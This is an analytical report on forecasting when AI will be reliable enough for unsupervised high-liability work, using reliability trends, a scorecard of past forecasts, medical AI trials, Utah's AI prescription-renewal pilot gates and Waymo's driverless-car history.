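Each additional nine of reliability requires a tenfold cut in the failure rate, or 3.32 halvings, which takes between 7.3 and 9.3 years at this pace. If AI reaches 97% in 2030, it will reach 99% in about 2034 and 99.9% between 2041 and 2044. If it reaches only 88% in 2030, it won't reach 99% until 2038 at the earliest, or 99.9% until the second half of the 2040s.

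| Basis | Failure-halving time | Time per nine |
|---|---|---|
| METR since 2023, constant hazard | 4.3 months | 1.2 years |
| METR 2019–2025, constant hazard | 7 months | 1.9 years |
| AA-Omniscience, questions without a right answer | 13 months | 3.6 years |
| MIT study | 26 to 34 months | 7.3 to 9.3 years |
| AA-Omniscience, false answers | 32 months | 8.9 years |

METR tests AI on tasks that a program can score, while the MIT study tests it on office tasks, many of which can't be scored that way. AI companies can train models heavily on tasks with automatic scoring because it gives immediate feedback on whether the model succeeded. The standards also differ. METR's tests are pass or fail, while workers in the MIT study decide whether a piece of writing is good enough to use, and two workers may disagree.

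Raters who reject sound results make progress look slower than it is, as faulty answer keys do. If they rejected 5% of sound results while the true failure rate fell from 20% to 10% in two years, the failure rate would appear to halve every 2.75 years. This could explain part of the gap with METR, but far from all of it.

How steeply success falls as tasks get longer probably explains more. On METR's curve, the odds of failure halve every D ÷ β months, where D is the horizon's doubling time and β is the steepness of that fall. Success falls much less steeply in the MIT study, which corresponds to a small β. With METR's 4.3-month doubling time, a β of about 0.15 would be enough to produce the MIT study's halving times.

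An agent that succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks would succeed on 29% of ten-hour tasks if the slope is 1, and on 74% if the slope is 0.15. When task length has so little effect on success, a large increase in the horizon reflects only a small improvement in the success rate. Both groups could therefore be measuring real progress, even though one reports a doubling every few months and the other a halving every few years.

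For most high-liability work, the MIT study is the better guide to the pace of improvement, because it includes such work and people judged the results. Firms also care more about how often AI fails at tasks of the length they already have than about whether it can take on longer ones. But the study's rate of improvement applies to AI that attempts every task. A firm that chooses a narrow job and has its system pass doubtful cases to a person could cut its failure rate tenfold much sooner.

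Neither trend has reached the reliability that high-liability work requires. Extending the MIT trend from 90% to 99.9% assumes that the last failures will be as easy to remove as the first. Extending the METR trend assumes that very short tasks lie on the same curve as long ones.

### Measuring against people instead of a fixed percentage

People don't complete every task either, and their success rate also falls as tasks get longer. Some forecasters would therefore drop the fixed 50% or 99% success thresholds and measure the task length up to which an AI agent is at least as reliable as a person. This is closer to the break-even rule, in which the threshold approaches the human error rate as the stakes rise.

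The change makes progress look faster. Once an agent is more reliable than people at every length, its human-relative horizon is infinite, so a trend in this measure can shoot upwards instead of doubling at a steady rate. For this reason, the proposal's author argues in the discussion thread *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* that METR's fixed percentages probably understate progress towards human level.

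The figure in the thread's title is about 845,000 years, which shows how unstable the measure is. The horizon is the point where two curves cross. When the curves are nearly parallel, a slight change in either one moves that point a long way. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, while people complete half of all 1.5-hour tasks. If the human slope is 0.4, the curves cross at about 770 hours. If it is 0.5, they cross at about 390,000 hours, or 45 years. The author concedes that current human baselines aren't good enough for an accurate prediction.

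METR designed its human data to measure how long tasks take, and the data are a poor guide to how often people fail. METR says its testers often failed for reasons largely unrelated to the task. The results also depend heavily on who takes the test. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Hamilton's curve for people gives an absurd result at high reliability. With a human 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, it implies that people fail 1% of tasks that take 0.06 seconds.

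A clinic comparing AI with its doctors on prescription renewals needs only two error rates, one for the AI and one for the doctors, measured on the same cases. It doesn't need either curve, because its renewals are all about the same length.

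## The record of past forecasts

Past forecasts give some idea of how wrong a date extrapolated from a trend is likely to be, which the extrapolation itself doesn't show. People have been predicting dates for AI in high-liability work for at least ten years, and many of those dates have passed.

The forecasts scored here come from several sources. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, made his forecast about radiology at a conference in Toronto. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, published dated predictions on January 1, 2018 and has scored them every year since. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft, took its dates from manufacturers' plans. AI Impacts, a research group, asked 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016 when AI could do various tasks. Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores in 2021. The mathematician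 Terence Tao commented on a new mathematics test in 2024.

| Forecaster | Made | Date predicted | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 2016 | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Deep learning does better than radiologists | True on some narrow tests; people still read most scans |
| Ford | 2016 | 2021 | A ride service using cars with no steering wheel | Not met |
| Tesla | 2019 | 2020 | More than a million robotaxis | Not met; about 30 cars in 2025, with an employee in each |
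| Tesla | October 2025 | End of 2025 | 500 robotaxis in Austin | Target cut to about 60 a month later |
| Brooks | 2018 | Not before 2032 | Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within part of a major US city | Waymo offered something close about eight years earlier |
| Brooks | 2018 | Not before 2028 | Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Likely to hold; Waymo planned to reach ten in 2026 |
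| EASA | 2020 | 2025 | First approvals of machine learning | Leading candidate still in certification in October 2025 |
| EASA | 2020 | 2030 | Airliners with one pilot | Moved to about 2035 |
| EASA | 2020 | 2035 | Autonomous airliners | Moved to 2050 or later |
| AI Impacts survey | 2016 | 2026 | A high-school essay that earns a good grade | Met by about 2023 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2016 | 2027 | Driving a truck better than people | Not yet due |
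| AI Impacts survey | 2016 | About 2050 | Matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | Met in 2025 |
| Steinhardt's forecasters | 2021 | June 2022 | 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems | 50.3% |
| Tao | 2024 | Several years away at least | AI solves the hardest FrontierMath problems | 97.6% on a harder tier in September 2026 |

### Radiologists

The New Republic quotes Hinton as predicting in 2016 that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years, though it might take ten. In the same remark, he advised people to stop training radiologists. Gans, an economist who was in the audience, points out that only the prediction was within Hinton's expertise.

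The advice to stop training radiologists turned out badly. The number of radiologists enrolled to treat Medicare patients rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News (2024). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, cites an economist's estimate of about 10% growth over the past ten years. Some of this growth only kept pace with the population. There were 11.1 radiologists per 100,000 people in 2010 and 11.5 in 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*.

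Vacancies are better evidence that hospitals still want radiologists. In May 2026 there were 7,469 job postings, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. Training takes five or six years, so if hospitals had stopped admitting trainees in 2016, almost no new radiologists would have qualified after about 2022.

Hinton now says his forecast that AI would replace radiologists was "a bad prediction" and "way early". In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he explains that cheaper readings led doctors to order more scans. He had also based his idea of a radiologist's job on a former student who only read scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually.

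The date forecast for AI to make fewer errors than radiologists was the first of the three to slip. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a 2017 model that detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, so the forecast came true almost at once for one narrow task. But most such models look for a single finding in a single kind of scan, and their accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals.

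The evidence was also slow to arrive. Among models from 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from only one hospital. Acceptance has been even slower, because Medicare and Medicaid pay for a reading only if a licensed physician makes the final interpretation. Insurers have also been reluctant to cover software that works without a physician.

There are exceptions for easy cases. In September 2026, the company Vara obtained European certification for software that reports normal breast scans without direct review by a radiologist (Blake, 2026, *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*). The certification came just within Hinton's ten years, but it covers only normal results from one kind of scan.

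Even if AI had been accurate and accepted, it might not have reduced the number of radiologists. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals, which found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI had taken over all of that work and the other tasks had grown in line with the number of scans, hospitals would have needed 56% more scans to keep the same radiologists busy (1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.56). Caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, so demand could have replaced some of the lost work but probably not all. Radiologists who work remotely and mostly read scans would have lost a larger share of their work.

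### Driverless cars

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces a list of 20 predictions about driverless cars by major executives, dating from 2017. Eighteen of them were due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none of those has come true. Many people at the time expected to buy a car that could drive itself anywhere, but today's driverless services are taxis that operate in limited areas.

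The error rate probably held most of these companies back. Regulators let Waymo carry passengers without a driver, so a rival with an equally safe car should have been able to get permission too. When Tesla opened its service in Austin in 2025, it still needed an employee in the front passenger seat, and it reported at least seven accidents by October. Brooks adds that Tesla appeared unable to get permits in the other cities where it wanted to operate that year, so acceptance was a second obstacle. But Tesla still needed an employee on board, so it had not yet shown that its cars were safe without one.

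Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, won acceptance too early. It was already carrying passengers in San Francisco when one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian in 2023. General Motors suspended the service and later closed it.

Brooks made most of his own predictions in the form "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction is wrong only if the event comes sooner, so someone who always named a distant year would almost never be wrong. These predictions are informative only when the event follows fairly soon after the date. Brooks thinks that, overall, even these predictions were slightly too optimistic.

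The prediction about taxis that stop anywhere was too pessimistic. By the end of 2024, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that, Brooks writes, "looks and feels like this". Brooks does not fully concede the error, because remote staff help cars that get stuck and passengers can't always choose where to get out. But the staff do not approve every manoeuvre in advance, so the service is unsupervised in the sense that matters for liability.

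Brooks has also applied this objection unevenly. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he agrees to count services with remote staff towards the 50-city prediction, which he still expects to get right. If he also counted them towards the 2032 prediction, his only reason not to score it as a miss would be his complaint about drop-off points.

Some deployment forecasts have been accurate. Waymo promised to open in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and it did. It was forecasting only a year ahead, and its cars were already carrying passengers in three other cities.

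### AI in the cockpit

EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0* (February 2020) forecast the first approvals of machine learning in 2025, single-pilot airliners in 2030 and autonomous airliners in 2035. *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) kept the first date but moved single-pilot airliners to about 2035 and full autonomy to 2050 or later. The forecast wait for single-pilot airliners therefore grew from ten years to about 12.

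EASA wrote in 2023 that it had expected to revise the first timeline, and that an aggressive schedule had helped it produce guidance early. A date that serves partly as a target tends to be optimistic, so forecasters should discount it.

The 2025 date concerned tools that assist pilots. The leading candidate was PilotEye, which looks for other aircraft and warns the crew. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) predicted certification by the end of that year, although regulators had completed only two of four audits by June. In October, AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, said PilotEye was still going through certification. *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024) reported that EASA already had a framework for approving such a tool. The delay therefore seems to have come from the evidence needed for approval.

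A lack of evidence and acceptance held back single-pilot flying. Reuters' *European regulator rules out single-pilot flying by 2030* reported that EASA was still considering letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise from 2027, with a second pilot on board. Dubois's *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* describes a later EASA report that favoured keeping two pilots at the controls. EASA attributed the delay to full autonomy to the state of AI technology, which suggests that the error rate was the obstacle there.

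EASA also set dates for its own guidance, and its delays were longer for guidance on more autonomous AI. It published guidance on AI that assists pilots in December 2021, as planned. It released draft guidance on AI that works jointly with people in February 2023, shortly after its 2022 target. Its first roadmap scheduled guidance on more autonomous systems for 2024, but the draft didn't appear until June 2026, as AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports.

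### Test scores that rose faster than expected

Forecasts of test scores, by contrast, have often been too low. In June 2022, the best score on MATH was 50.3%, about what Steinhardt's forecasters had expected for 2025. The best score on a broad test of academic and professional knowledge was 67.5%, while they had expected 57.1%.

The forecasts were too optimistic about one of the four benchmarks, which measured whether image-recognition systems could withstand small, deliberate distortions of a picture. The forecast for it was 70.4% and the result was 66.6%. One miss can't establish a trend, but of the four, this benchmark came closest to measuring reliability under changed conditions.

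Progress on FrontierMath was faster still. Tao thought the problems would resist AI "for several years at least". Epoch AI, which runs the test, later added a harder top tier, and the best score on it was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026 the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. The failure rate fell from about 95% to 2.4%, halving 5.3 times in 14 months, or once every 2.6 months. The fastest trend calculated from METR's data implies a longer halving time of 3.6 months.

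The researchers in the AI Impacts survey were furthest off on the Putnam mathematics competition. They expected AI to match the best entrants in about 2050, but by late 2025 a DeepSeek model had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's exam, where the best human score was 90. The same researchers were too optimistic about physical work. Their median date for a robot that folds laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker was about 2022, and no robot could do it by then.

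### Does the pattern hold?

These cases suggest that forecasters expect high test scores later than they arrive and unsupervised deployment earlier than it happens. Part of that impression comes from which forecasts people remember. Hinton says the remark was "just a lecture" and not meant as a public statement. It would probably have been forgotten if it had been right. Brooks chose the executives' predictions to illustrate hype. Cautious forecasts get less attention. For example, Gans and two co-authors wrote in a book on the economics of AI that people would keep five roles in medical imaging, at least in the short and medium term.

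Sets of forecasts recorded in advance are less open to this bias. The AI Impacts survey supports the first half of the pattern for written and mathematical work, but not for laundry. It can't test the second half, because researchers were told to estimate when a leading laboratory could build a system for each task, ignoring whether anyone would choose to. EASA's roadmap tests the second half, and both of its later dates slipped by at least five years. But those dates cover only aviation, which has unusually strict rules.

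The clearest exception is Waymo, which arrived well before Brooks expected. Regulators and hospitals also do not always wait for good evidence before accepting a technology. American regulators approved software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998, and doctors were using it for about 74% of mammograms by 2010. Mousa describes a study of 43 clinics in which those that adopted such software performed 20% more biopsies and found no more cancers. This was supervised use, since doctors still read every scan.

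There is still good reason to expect the pattern to continue. One model from one company is enough to reach a test score, but unsupervised deployment normally requires a low enough error rate, then evidence of it, then acceptance. Suppose each step has a 70% chance of happening by a given year if the steps before it have happened. The chance of all three is 0.7³, or about 34%. A forecaster who considered only the first step would name a date that is too early, even if they judged correctly how fast AI was improving.

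This suggests forecasting the three steps separately. Adding a fixed delay to every deployment date would have improved the forecasts for Tesla and the single-pilot airliner, but it would have made Brooks's forecast of driverless taxis even worse.

### What panels and markets forecast now

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The experts forecast that 4% of US work hours would be "assisted by generative AI" in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, as estimated by a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study or a similar one. These forecasts are quoted in Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*.

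Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, has two markets on the same question. Their prices imply a median of just under 10% for 2027 and about 24% for 2030 (*Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*). Few people have traded in either market, so the gap between these figures and the panel's means little.

The panel probably underestimated the share of work that would be AI-assisted in 2025. A survey published by the St. Louis Fed put the share at 5.7% in August of that year. But "assisted" work includes a lawyer who asks AI for a first draft and then checks every line, so the share could reach 18% without any regulated task being done unsupervised.

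A question about driverless taxis is closer to high-liability work. The panel's median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. The general public's median forecast was 12%. That share depends on safety, but also on how many cars companies can build and how many cities allow them, so a low figure in 2030 would not show that the cars were unsafe.

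Radiology employment is still forecast to grow. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that it will rise 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% across all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* projects 47,119 Medicare-enrolled radiologists in 2055, up 25.7% from 2023, if training places stay at their 2024 level. That study extrapolates from training places and departures from the profession, so it is weak evidence about what AI will be able to do.

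The wording of a question can matter more than the choice of forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its report because it had misframed one question. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, panelists were predicting what other panelists would later say rather than giving the probability of an event.

AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers asked about full automation in two ways. The median date for a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. For every occupation becoming fully automatable, it was 2116. Because an occupation is largely a set of tasks, most of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording. A forecast that AI will "do a doctor's job" by some year therefore needs to specify whether that means writing prescriptions accurately or practising medicine without a doctor.

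## Medical trials and supervised pilots

Only results from real patients can settle whether an AI can safely do part of a doctor's job. Researchers can check its answers against a more thorough examination, compare what happens to patients with and without it, or count how often doctors agree with it. Counting agreement is quick and cheap, and Utah's pilots rely on it, but it misses the AI's mistakes when doctors agree with them.

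### An AI that diagnoses without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices any loss of sight. IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, analyses photographs of the retina taken by a clinic's staff, without a doctor reading them. If it finds more than mild disease, it refers the patient to an eye doctor. Otherwise, it advises another test in 12 months.

The company and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set the pass marks before the trial. The system had to detect more than 85% of patients with the disease (sensitivity) and clear more than 82.5% of those without it (specificity). *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) treats sensitivity as the measure of safety, because the system's main job is to find people who need an eye doctor. It also cites earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined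 eyes directly found between 33% and 73% of cases. The 85% mark was well above this human baseline, though it still allowed the system to miss about one case in seven.

The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Specialists at a separate reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and the researchers took those grades as correct. Of the 819 patients with usable results, 198 had the disease. IDx-DR detected 173 of them (87.4%) and missed 25. It cleared 556 of the 621 others (89.5%) and wrongly referred 65. After adjusting for the extra high-risk patients recruited, the researchers put sensitivity at 87.2% and specificity at 90.7%. The system gave no result for another 33 patients, about 4%, because it rated their photographs as too poor to analyse.

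IDx-DR was thus wrong about 90 of 819 patients, an error rate of 11%, which is less than one nine of reliability. The FDA still authorised it for unsupervised use in April 2018. A low standard makes sense for eye screening because a wrong referral leads to an unnecessary appointment and many people with diabetes skip their eye examinations altogether. A missed case should also be checked again within a year, whereas a wrong prescription renewal can do harm much sooner.

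The trial also shows that a system can pass even though its true performance may be below the pass mark. Measured sensitivity was above the required 85%, but with only 198 diseased patients, the 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%.

Few clinics adopted the system. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Kevin Wu and colleagues, 2023) found 15,097 claims for AI diagnosis of diabetic eye disease up to June 2023. The billing code took effect only in 2021, and it also covers rival products. Even if the database captured only a tenth of all claims, the total would equal about 0.4% of the roughly 38 million Americans with diabetes. Use of medical AI was also concentrated in richer, urban areas with academic hospitals, where eye doctors are easier to find. A correct forecast of when a regulator will first allow unsupervised use may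 therefore be many years too early as a forecast of when most patients will encounter it.

### AI beside a radiologist

The largest randomised trial of AI in breast screening measured what happened to about 106,000 Swedish women after they were screened. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., January 2026) reports the full results. For half the women, two radiologists read each scan, as is normal in Sweden. For the other half, an AI scored each scan for risk. One radiologist then read most of the scans and two read the riskiest, with the AI's marks on suspicious areas to help them.

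Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI reduced the number of readings by 44%. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a 12% reduction that could be due to chance, since the confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and the result narrowly met that test.

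Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening and the next scheduled one, are a better measure of an AI's reliability than its rate of agreement with radiologists. If the AI and the radiologist both miss a tumour, the agreement rate counts the case as a success, but the tumour still appears in the hospital's records a year later.

The trial still provides little evidence of how well AI would perform alone, because a radiologist read every scan. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 70% of cancers and the AI points out 35% of the rest. Together they find 80.5%, the figure in the trial, even if the AI would have missed many of the radiologist's 70% on its own. The trial supports dropping the second reader for most scans, a much smaller change than the one Hinton forecast.

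Measuring outcomes also takes time. The women joined between April 2021 and December 2022, and the researchers then waited two years for interval cancers to appear. By the time they published, the software they had tested was several years old.

### What Utah's gates can detect

Utah's pilots work faster by measuring agreement with doctors. In one, Legion Health's AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants. It must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or a severe side effect. For the first 250 requests, a physician reviews each case before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and the agreement rate must exceed 98%, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. For the next 1,000, physicians review each case afterwards, and the rate must exceed 99%. After that, they check a random sample each month.

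Five disagreements in 250 would be exactly 98%, so Legion can have at most four. If the true disagreement rate is d and the cases are independent, the chance of passing is

sum over i from 0 to 4 of C(250, i) × dⁱ × (1 − d)²⁵⁰⁻ⁱ

where C(250, i) is the number of ways to choose which i cases the doctor disputes. The second gate works the same way, with at most nine disagreements in 1,000.

| True disagreement rate | Chance of passing the first gate | Chance of passing the second gate |
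|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | About 0.5% |
| 3% | 13% | Almost none |

The second gate stops nearly every system with a disagreement rate of 2% and passes nearly every system at 0.5%. The first gate is much weaker, but passing it ends review before the patient gets the pills, so by the definition used here, unsupervised use starts after 250 cases. A system with a 3% disagreement rate has about a one-in-eight chance of passing the first gate. Doctors would then dispute about 30 of the next 1,000 renewals, but only after the prescriptions had gone out.

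A system can also pass when its true disagreement rate is higher than the pass mark allows. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, four disagreements in 250 are consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.6%, and nine in 1,000 with a rate of up to about 1.6%.

Doctronic's gate was looser still, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Physicians were to review renewals for the first 250 patients in advance and for the next 1,000 afterwards, then 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state has since tightened the rule, so each group of medications now needs its own 250 prescriptions, and the office must still approve the move to the second phase. This helps with the problem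 of small subgroups, because under the old rule Doctronic could have passed mostly on allergy tablets and then renewed lisinopril without review.

The monthly samples would be slow to catch a fault. Suppose Doctronic renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians check 50 of them. If an update raises the disagreement rate from 1% to 3%, there is a 22% chance that the month's sample contains no disagreements.

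### From 99% agreement to 91%

Doctronic's application to the state cited a study of its own system. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) compared Doctronic's AI with clinicians in 500 online urgent-care visits. The AI's treatment plan was compatible with the clinician's in 496 visits (99.2%), and their leading diagnoses matched in 81%.

That 99.2% is weak evidence about prescription renewals. The patients mostly had new complaints, such as sinusitis and flu. The clinicians received the AI's notes before they saw the patient, which probably made their plans more like the AI's. A language model judged whether the two plans were compatible. A physician reviewed the cases with mismatched diagnoses and preferred the AI's work in 36% of them and the clinician's in 9%, but could usually tell which notes the AI had written. The research team worked for Doctronic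 and included its two founders.

Physicians agreed with the AI less often in the pilot. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician then reviewed the case. The first or second physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

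The AI passed the remaining 28% of requests to a physician. Physicians thought it was right to do so in 69% of these cases and overly cautious in 31%. Across all requests, the first physician agreed with the AI about 85% of the time (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69).

The pilot's agreement rate is 85%, 91% or 97%, depending on who counts and what they include. If Doctronic faced gates like Legion's, its chance of passing the first would be about one in a million with 9% disagreement and 13% with 3% disagreement.

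The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favour because the second physician saw only the cases the first had questioned. The second opinion could therefore turn a disagreement into an agreement, but never the reverse. A fairer method would also send a second physician a random sample of the renewals the first approved.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians who objected often wanted confirmation such as laboratory results. Pharmacy records don't include laboratory results, so some of the 9% may reflect a real weakness in the system, even where a second physician was willing to go ahead without those results.

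Over-caution is a less serious error, and the state said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. If the system approved every request physicians thought it had been too cautious about, its approval rate would rise from 72% to about 81%. But the tuned system would need some retesting.

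### How far doctors agree with each other

An AI can't agree with all its reviewers more often than they agree among themselves, unless it changes its answers to match each reviewer. Suppose two qualified doctors reviewing the same renewals agree on 95% of them. If one of them secretly did the AI's job, that doctor would have about a 0.5% chance of passing Legion's first gate. A flawless AI could fail too, because its reviewers would sometimes be wrong.

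A company can still honestly meet such a strict agreement requirement if it accepts only easy cases, on which nearly all doctors agree. Legion's narrow list of drugs and many exclusions should help it do this. A company can also pass because reviewers defer to the AI. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, warned of this "automation bias" in a letter about the Doctronic pilot. Raising the required agreement rate makes this problem worse, since it gives a company more reason to hire reviewers who rarely object.

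High agreement can also hide errors that the AI and the doctor share. Suppose a hospital has stopped the drug for 2% of patients, but neither the AI nor the reviewing doctor can see the hospital's note. The gate could then record 100% agreement even though both were wrong about one patient in 50.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies, under its *Regulatory Relief Process*, to publish how often doctors disagree with the AI, alongside a measured rate of disagreement between doctors. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with Doctronic's AI as often as they agree with each other, but gives neither rate.

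Even if the rates of disagreement were equal, the disagreements could differ in seriousness. Doctors might differ over whether a healthy patient needs a blood test this month or next, while the AI overlooks a dangerous interaction. Doctronic therefore also rates the risk in each disputed case. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot, the cases reported so far ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", and neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. This is only partly reassuring, because even if none of the first 250 patients suffered serious harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious harm would be about 1.2%. That bound would also apply only to renewals checked by a doctor.

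### The medical board's objections

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. Its members complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without being reassessed may stay on outdated or poorly suited treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that practising specialists had vetted the plan and that a physician was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. It also said that patients still had to see a physician at regular intervals, and invited the board to examine the data and future proposals. The board and the office have since set up a joint working group.

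The reply answered the board's worry about immediate danger, since physicians supervised the first phase. But the board also objected to renewals without a clinician's judgement, and the pilot is meant to test whether those are safe. The reply was less convincing on this point, because physician review in the first phase can't show that later phases will be safe without it.

In June, the American College of Physicians argued that agreement rates alone don't show that a system is safe to work independently. It asked for independent, peer-reviewed studies of whether the AI misses clinically important problems or treats some groups of patients worse. Those studies would have to be more like the Swedish trial, with many more patients and a longer wait for results.

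Critics also asked who would pay for mistakes. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget. She also warned that once regulators accept a system, its maker may change it substantially without facing the same scrutiny.

Politico reported at the launch that Doctronic had bought a malpractice policy covering the AI system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now requires companies to carry such insurance or self-insure, and forbids broad disclaimers of liability. An insurer takes on much less risk when doctors check every prescription than when the AI works alone, so Doctronic's policy is only weak evidence that insurers accept unsupervised use.

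### The October expansion

Utah announced new health care AI pilots and outside evaluators on October 5, 2026 (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The new pilots cover first prescriptions for acne, additional prescription renewals and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). All three could eventually work without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

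The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, goes further than the renewal pilots because the AI makes a diagnosis and starts a treatment. The state has limited possible harm by allowing only low-risk creams and gels for adults with mild acne. At first, two physicians must independently approve every prescription. To move past this stage, the AI needs at least 95% agreement with them over hundreds of cases, and it must never miss a "hard stop", such as a pregnancy, that should block the prescription.

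Nolla's task is harder than Legion's, but its agreement threshold is lower. That is reasonable if a disputed acne cream does less harm than a disputed antidepressant. The rule on hard stops looks stricter, but a perfect record proves little if only a few of the patients should trigger a hard stop.

Stanford Law School criticised the Doctronic pilot in March for having no plans for independent evaluation or for publishing its results. The new arrangements address the first criticism by having auditing firms and academic health organisations examine anonymised records of the AI's decisions and try to get past its safeguards. A severe adverse event will return a pilot to full physician review. But if the evaluators have only the information the AI collected, they will also miss the hospital notes that were hidden from it. They would need patients' full records, or follow-up with the patients,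 to count the resulting errors.

| Pilot | Test for ending review before dispensing | Phase reached |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 prescriptions in each medication group, and state approval | Still the first in June 2026 |
| Legion Health | Over 98% agreement on 250 requests | No current phase in the state's FAQ |
| Nolla Health | At least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases, and no missed hard stops | Approved by October 2026; starts with full review |
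| August AI (renewals) | Benchmarks in its agreement | Approved by October 2026; starts with full review |

Doctronic's first year ended in October 2026, and continuing required a new decision by the state. The office can grant up to two 12-month extensions, which companies may need. At 100 reviewed renewals a month, Legion would take twelve and a half months to pass both its gates, slightly longer than its pilot's initial term.

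## Driverless cars in service

Utah's pilot programs have not yet shown whether AI can renew prescriptions without a doctor's review, but driving is a high-liability job that AI already does unsupervised and on a large scale. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas. Its history shows the order in which one service became reliable enough, demonstrated that reliability and gained acceptance.

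### From test drivers to paying passengers

Waymo first tested its cars with trained operators ready to take over. Its cars had driven 6.1 million miles in Phoenix by the time it opened its driverless service to the public there in 2020, but only 65,000 of those miles were with nobody at the wheel, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020).

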